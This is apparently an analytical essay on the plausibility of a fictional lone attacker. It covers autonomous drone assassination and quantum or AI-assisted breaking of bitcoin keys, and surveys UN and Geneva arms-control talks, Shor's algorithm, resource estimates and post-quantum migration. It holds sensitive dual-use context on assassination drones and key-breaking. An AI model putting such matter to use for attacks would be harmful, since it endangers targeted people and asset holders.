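Research on much larger attacks gives good reason to doubt that Rousseau's campaign is plausible. In a 2022 chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke considered whether swarms of autonomous weapons could kill at least a million people across several regions. They thought it unlikely in the near term because limits on production and cost make swarms uncompetitive with existing means of mass destruction.

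Maas and his co-authors also describe what slows armies in adopting AI. New systems tend to be brittle, working well in some conditions and failing in others. The most capable AI requires expensive hardware and scarce experts, and spying on a rival or taking apart a captured weapon is only of limited help in catching up. Armies also have to change their organisation and habits to use a new technology. Early accidents can put commanders off, which might hold back applications such as complex, coordinated swarms.

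Several of these barriers would be higher for one man. Rousseau has no staff to test the drones in different weather or repair the ones that fail. He must move them across borders and find out where dozens of well-guarded people will be on the same day. If the first killings come early, the other targets go into hiding. By comparison, Ukraine's security service spent about 18 months preparing its attack on Russian airbases on 1 June 2025. It launched 117 drones from places near the bases, with a pilot for each drone. The targets were parked bombers, which are far larger and easier to hit than a guarded person.

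Some of the barriers would hardly affect Rousseau, though. He has no procurement office to satisfy and no commanders to persuade, and an accident that kills a bystander might not stop him. The threshold of a million deaths is also much too high for him, since he would achieve most of his purpose if a few dozen drones reached the right people. The argument that swarms are a poor weapon of mass destruction therefore largely doesn't apply to assassination.

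Supporters of the opposite view can point to lower prices and more widespread skills. Seven years after the Caracas attack, Ukraine was buying attack drones in bulk for less than a seventh of the reported price of the model used there. Companies now sell steering software that once took a team of engineers to develop. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or about $1,500 per kit. Such kits are not sold to the public, but techniques spread, and many thousands of people have learned to build and fly armed drones since 2022.

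The trend makes a drone attack by one person on one leader steadily more plausible. It does less to make simultaneous attacks on dozens of people in many countries plausible, because cheaper drones do not make it easier to locate the victims or get the weapons near them undetected. The evidence so far suggests that attacks on the scale described in the story would still require an organisation.

Kallenborn has argued since 2020 that armed, fully autonomous swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction. A UN commission defined that category in 1948 as nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons of comparable destructive effect. He argues that a large enough swarm could kill on that scale, and that its machines could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians. If governments accepted the label, they could use existing methods of controlling these weapons,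 including export limits and the threat of severe retaliation.

Maas and colleagues' reasoning counts against this, at least for now, because a swarm with comparable effect would cost too much. Rousseau's drones also fit the category badly because he wants them to kill only the people on a list, and a weapon that does this well is highly discriminating, however horrible its purpose.

### Votes in New York

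Governments have voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023 in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) gives the first result as 164 in favour and 5 against, with 8 abstentions, on a resolution asking the Secretary-General to report on states' views. Russia and India were among the votes against, and China abstained. In 2024 the committee voted 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) reports that when the full Assembly voted, Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed the resolution, while China, India, Israel and Ukraine were among those abstaining. Ukraine's abstention is understandable, since it relies on drones to hold off a larger army.

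The 2025 resolution passed the committee by 156 votes to 5. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), its concerns included the spread of these weapons to "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors", a description that fits Rousseau fairly well. The campaign was disappointed that the text only encouraged further exchanges and left the work to the talks in Geneva. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025, by 164 votes to 6. In October 2026, 163 states backed another resolution.

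General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, however large the majority. The opponents also include states whose consent matters most. The United States did not oppose the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, but in November 2025 it joined Russia in opposing two others on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. One of these called for human control over nuclear command systems, a safeguard against the kind of escalation that Lee feared. France and Britain also voted against the nuclear resolution in the full Assembly, according to the United Nations.

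### The Geneva talks and the missed deadline

The forum for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members meet in Geneva and have discussed these weapons for more than a decade. The convention produced the ban on blinding lasers that Lee found encouraging. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

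In October 2023, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, joined the head of the International Committee of the Red Cross in calling on states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons, as quoted by Stop Killer Robots. The Associated Press instead describes the deadline Guterres set as one for starting negotiations. Governments neither concluded a treaty nor started negotiating one by the deadline.

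States came closer to regulating autonomous weapons in 2026 than in earlier years. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the two organisations renewed their joint appeal in August, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". On 5 September nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, a first step towards treaty talks, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Lee had expected regulation to fail partly because such weapons are hard to define, so this was real progress, though campaigners complained that the United States and Russia had weakened the text.

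In October 50 states led by Ireland proposed a timetable. Experts would have negotiated for 25 days during 2027 and delivered a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises *Guardian* reporting.

The convention's review conference opened on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The most detailed account of what followed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), by Magnus Løvold, a campaigner for a treaty at the advocacy group Lex International. He writes that a clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Over the week, supporters of the protocol gave up one phrase after another to try to win over Russia and the United States. A "protocol" became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in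 the morning on Saturday, after the conference should have ended, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

States thus agreed to draw up an instrument by consensus by 2028, without deciding whether it will be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the glass could be seen as half full or half empty. Løvold concluded that serious states would have to negotiate elsewhere. A treaty negotiated outside the convention could avoid the veto, as the bans on landmines and cluster munitions did,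 but the main military powers would probably not join it, just as several of them did not join those bans.

### What the main governments want

The United States largely prefers to leave controls to each state under the existing laws of war, and opposes new binding rules. Its senior officers often say they want a human in the loop, but Scharre told 80,000 Hours that this is not official policy. Russia also holds that existing law is enough, and its delegates in Geneva reportedly said they had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) names Israel as a third opponent of binding rules. Lee predicted in 2021 that the United States, Russia and Britain would be the main obstacles. He was right about the first two, and Britain did not sign the Irish-led proposal.

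China's position is less clear. It said in 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it has since defined unacceptable weapons very narrowly. Among other things, they must be impossible to stop after launch, so the definition would exclude a drone with an off switch even if no one used the switch.

Around 100 states support a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Most favour a two-tier approach, which would ban some of the weapons and set conditions on the use of the rest. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish negotiations within a year.

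Scharre has long doubted that a comprehensive ban is achievable, because armies see too much value in autonomy and cannot easily verify that their rivals have given it up. In a 2024 article for *Foreign Affairs* he argued for narrower agreements, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Armies have more use for autonomy against missiles, radars and vehicles than against individual soldiers, so they would give up less under a ban on weapons that target people than under a comprehensive one. The narrower ban would also cover the weapons most likely to kill civilians by mistake, because a fighter in ordinary clothes is harder to recognise than a tank.

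Unlike the compromise that Russell described, Scharre's ban would cover Rousseau's drones whatever their size. It could keep governments from stockpiling such weapons, which someone like Rousseau might steal or buy. But the software that recognises vehicles is similar enough to the software that recognises people that a skilled owner could convert a permitted drone into a forbidden one.

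## Quantum codebreaking from Lee's forecast to 2026

Codebreaking, the other half of the plot, gives Rousseau both his money and his access to locked systems. A large quantum computer could defeat public-key cryptography, in which each user has a secret key and a published key. Ordinary computers cannot feasibly work out the secret key from the published one.

### Bitcoin's keys and Shor's algorithm

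A bitcoin key pair comes from an elliptic curve. Bitcoin's curve is the set of whole-number points (x, y) that satisfy y² = x³ + 7 when the arithmetic wraps around at a very large prime number, as hours wrap around at twelve. A fixed rule adds any two points on the curve to give a third. Everyone starts from the same published point, G. The owner picks a random secret number k, up to 256 binary digits long, and adds up k copies of G. The result, K = kG, is the public key.

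Computing K from k is quick because repeated doubling gives 2G, 4G, then 8G, so a few hundred additions are enough for any k. Finding k from K is the elliptic curve discrete logarithm problem. The best published general method for ordinary computers takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, or about ten quintillion years at a trillion steps a second.

To spend a coin, the owner uses k to sign a transaction. Anyone can check the signature against K without learning k. No bank oversees the system, so anyone who can produce a valid signature can take the coin, and the victim has no one to appeal to.

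Shor's algorithm, which the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994, computes k from K by finding a repeating pattern. Take the function f(a, b) = aG + bK. Since K = kG, this equals (a + bk)G, so raising a by k and lowering b by 1 leaves the result unchanged. A quantum computer can hold a and b in a superposition of all their possible values and compute f on the whole superposition. The quantum Fourier transform then makes a measurement likely to return numbers from which an ordinary computer can quickly calculate k. A measurement returns only one outcome, and the method works only because f repeats, so the common description of it as trying every key at once is misleading.

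An attacker needs K to begin. Most later bitcoin addresses contain only a hash of K, a code computed from it that Shor's algorithm cannot turn back into K, and the owner reveals K when spending. But in the network's first years, many transactions put K directly into the public ledger. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, a paper mostly by researchers at Google, count more than 1.7 million bitcoins in this early form. Satoshi Nakamoto's coins are among them, so they are a sensible target for the story's hackers.

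### Lee's forecast and the falling estimates

In his essay, Lee gives an 80 percent chance that by 2041 someone will have built a quantum computer with 4,000 logical qubits and over a million physical ones. A physical qubit is one unit of hardware, such as a superconducting circuit or a trapped atom. It makes errors too often for a long calculation, so engineers combine many physical qubits into one reliable logical qubit.

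Lee's figure of four thousand logical qubits is more than bitcoin requires. Roetteler and Naehrig (2017), in *Quantum Resource Estimates for Computing Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, found that Shor's algorithm needs at most 9n + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 10 logical qubits for an n-bit curve, where the brackets mean rounding up. For bitcoin's 256-bit curve, that is 2,304 + 16 + 10, or 2,330. Lee's figure is closer to older estimates for 2,048-bit RSA, the other main public-key system, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Roetteler and Naehrig concluded that elliptic curves are easier for a quantum computer to break than RSA, because they use much shorter keys for the same protection against ordinary computers.

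The resources needed to break a key include Toffoli gates as well as qubits. These gates are three-qubit operations that take up most of the running time. The 2017 formula allows up to about 129 billion of them for a 256-bit key. Researchers can usually reduce the number of qubits by using more gates, or the reverse. For instance, a recent preprint by Chevignard and others needs only 1,100 logical qubits but more than 100 billion gates. *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that needs 1,333 logical qubits, compared with 2,124 in an earlier design of the same kind.

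Babbush and colleagues reduced both numbers at once. They estimated that the machine would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than the 9 million in Daniel Litinski's 2023 estimate. The Paris company Alice & Bob gave a still lower estimate in October 2026, according to InternetUA's *Вчені оцінили злом криптографії біткоїна квантовим компʼютером в 62 хвилини* (2026).

| Estimate for one 256-bit key | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Physical qubits |
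|---|---|---|---|
| Roetteler and Naehrig, 2017 | 2,330 | up to 129 billion | – |
| Litinski, 2023 | over 2,200 | about 200 million | about 9 million |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewest qubits | 1,200 | 90 million | under 500,000 |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewest gates | 1,450 | 70 million | under 500,000 |
| Alice & Bob, 2026, via InternetUA | – | – | about 29,600 |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others. Alice & Bob's design uses "cat qubits", which suppress one of the two main kinds of error, and the estimate assumes that this kind happens roughly once a century per qubit. No existing system has the required properties. In the company's parallel estimate for RSA, allowing such an error once an hour doubles the number of qubits. The Google estimate assumes hardware much more like what laboratories already have, apart from its size.

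Google's researchers withheld their circuits to avoid helping attackers and instead released a zero-knowledge proof, which lets outsiders confirm that a secret circuit works without seeing it. Their program tested the circuit for the main step, adding two points on the curve, on nine thousand random inputs. By October, *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) had described an 893-qubit circuit for this step that stays within Google's limit on gates. Keeping the details secret seems to have delayed a comparable public circuit by about half a year.

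Google estimates that a fast machine would take 18 to 23 minutes to break one key. A machine prepared in advance could finish about 9 minutes after receiving a public key. Bitcoin takes 10 minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might even intercept coins whose public keys had been hidden until the owner spent them.

Stealing Nakamoto's coins doesn't require such a race, because their keys have been public since the network's first years. Researchers studying the early ledger attribute about 1.1 million coins to Nakamoto, in lots of 50 under some 22,000 separate keys. At 18 minutes per key, one machine would need about nine months to break them all. Trapped atoms and ions are at least a hundred times slower, so a machine built from them would need 30 hours or more per key and some 75 years for all of them.

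### How far the hardware has come

Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025) describes superconducting devices from IBM and Google with over 100 qubits and error rates approaching one in a thousand. The Google estimate assumes an error rate these devices have nearly reached, but it requires a machine almost 5,000 times larger. Physicists at Caltech trapped about 6,100 atoms as qubits in 2025, but holding qubits in place is far short of running Shor's algorithm on them. On 6 December 2026, CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reported that no quantum computer able to break today's encryption exists and that one could be years away.

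The largest superconducting machines would have to double in size about every 15 months to grow from 100 qubits to 500,000 in the 15 years to 2041. Google's chips went from 53 qubits in 2019 to 105 in 2024, which is one doubling in five years, although the company was mainly working on reducing errors during that time. IBM's published plan is much faster, with 2,000 logical qubits by 2033, which in theory is enough to break bitcoin's keys.

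Lee's forecast therefore looks reasonable. He was right that a codebreaking quantum computer would not exist by 2026, and theorists now estimate that one would need only half the million physical qubits he thought necessary. His 80 percent estimate still depends on engineers reaching and sustaining a rate of growth they have not yet shown.

### The switch to new codes

The defence is post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and has no known weakness that a quantum computer could exploit in practice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first standards for it in 2024. They include ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. Both are based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, in hundreds of dimensions.

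Google aims to complete its switch by 2029. A June 2026 executive order gives US agencies until 2035, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

Switching encryption is urgent even before the machine exists because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them later. A rule associated with the mathematician Michele Mosca says that data are at risk if the years they must stay secret plus the years needed to switch exceed the years until the machine exists. Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 15 years and needs 5 years to change its systems, and the machine arrives in 2041, 15 years from now. The hospital is already late, since its total of 20 years exceeds 15. A record it sends under the old system in 2031 must stay secret until 2046, but an eavesdropper could read it in 2041. If the machine arrives in 2033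 instead, even records sent in 2019 would become readable before their 15 years end.

The rule works differently for bitcoin, where the danger is forged signatures. Only the new keys have to stay secret after the switch, so an active owner only needs to move the coins in time. But the network must first agree on a new signature scheme. Post-quantum signatures take up far more space in the ledger, and past proposals that increased the load on the network have split the community.

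Nobody can move coins whose owners have died or lost their keys, so the switch can never be completed for them and they fail Mosca's test whenever the machine arrives. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoins are dormant and exposed. The network could leave them to be stolen, make them permanently unspendable ("burn" them), or limit how quickly anyone can spend them. Burning would protect everyone else from a sudden flood of stolen coins, but it would also confiscate the property of any owner who was only absent, possibly including Nakamoto. The Google paper recommends that the community burn the coins and that, in case it does not, governments legalise "digital salvage", modelled on the salvage of sunken treasure.

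If Lee and Chen's hackers wait until 2041, then, their prize may no longer be there to steal.

### Theft and break-ins without a quantum computer

In late October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that American investigators blamed a North Korean hacking group. Binance was investigating a compromised engineer's laptop, according to Radcliffe in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. Neither account involves breaking bitcoin's cryptography. Thieves can usually find a person or computer that already has access, which is much cheaper than building a machine to work out the key.

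AI has also made break-ins easier. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws, without human help, in almost every program the company's researchers tried, including several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use to encrypt data. The flaws in the libraries were programmers' mistakes, which can let an attacker past the encryption even if the mathematics is sound. In 2026, someone like Rousseau who wanted to get into secure systems would do better to look for a capable model without safeguards than to build a quantum computer.

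AI has also begun to help with the mathematics. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how a researcher at Anthropic used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, in September 2026. Two months later, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to forge signatures made with 1,024-bit RSA keys and to factor the keys, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). Keys of 1,024 bits are a legacy size, and those of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

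In a more serious disclosure on 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. In its guidance, the NSA tells them to remove several older methods, including some that cryptocurrencies use, but does not describe those methods as broken. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected, but they brought forward their own migration by several years, to the first half of 2027.

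Neither the companies nor the government has named the weakened systems. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. His *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) lists the curves he means, and bitcoin's is not among them, though it has the same key length. In a passage quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he adds that the attack probably runs on ordinary computers, since nobody has mentioned a leap in quantum hardware. Hurst (2026) is less sure. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, he points out that the NSA's earlier guidance already included the larger keys it still accepts as a stopgap, so their appearance on the new list reveals little. Hurst seems right about the list, but the companies' rush to change their own systems suggests that they found something substantial.

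Within hours of the warning, some bitcoin owners moved 50 bitcoins from each of four wallets that had been untouched since the network's first year to newer, safer addresses. The ledger shows only that someone had the right keys, so the transactions would have looked the same if a thief had broken those keys.

The new codes have also come under attack. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems that is far faster than earlier ones on large enough problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, concludes that the algorithm does not threaten ML-KEM or ML-DSA in practice. Breaking the smallest versions of these standards with it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, whereas Google's attack on a bitcoin key needs about 2²⁶ Toffoli gates. The group recommends continuing the switch to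 the new codes, with a wider choice of methods in case one fails. This seems sensible, since Anthropic reports that Claude also significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, within the same year.

### Could Rousseau build the machine in secret?

A lone physicist starting from the hardware of 2026 almost certainly could not build a codebreaking quantum computer in secret. Half a million superconducting qubits would need refrigeration close to absolute zero, a huge amount of control electronics, specialised suppliers and a large staff. A government could perhaps hide a project of that size. The physicist's task is also harder than a lone drone attacker's, because the attacker can buy working drones.

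The Google paper reduced the estimated number of physical qubits needed nearly 20-fold. If a private breakthrough like the one in the story let Rousseau reduce it again by the same factor, he would still need about 25,000 qubits, more than 200 times as many as the IBM and Google devices of late 2025 had.

He would have a better chance as an insider. By 2041 several companies may own suitable machines, and a trusted physicist might secretly run a calculation on one of them. He could do great damage by breaking a single well-chosen key, which would take 18 minutes. Public-key signatures also protect software updates and the remote administration of servers, so that key might let him pass off his own code as a manufacturer's. This makes the break-ins in the story easier to believe than the theft of the whole Nakamoto fortune, which would take nine months of computing and be visible to anyone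 watching the ledger.

The December disclosures suggest another route. If a mathematical shortcut let ordinary computers break bitcoin's elliptic curve, one person could find it, perhaps with an AI model's help, and keep it secret. That would make a character like Rousseau more plausible, though he would not need a quantum computer.
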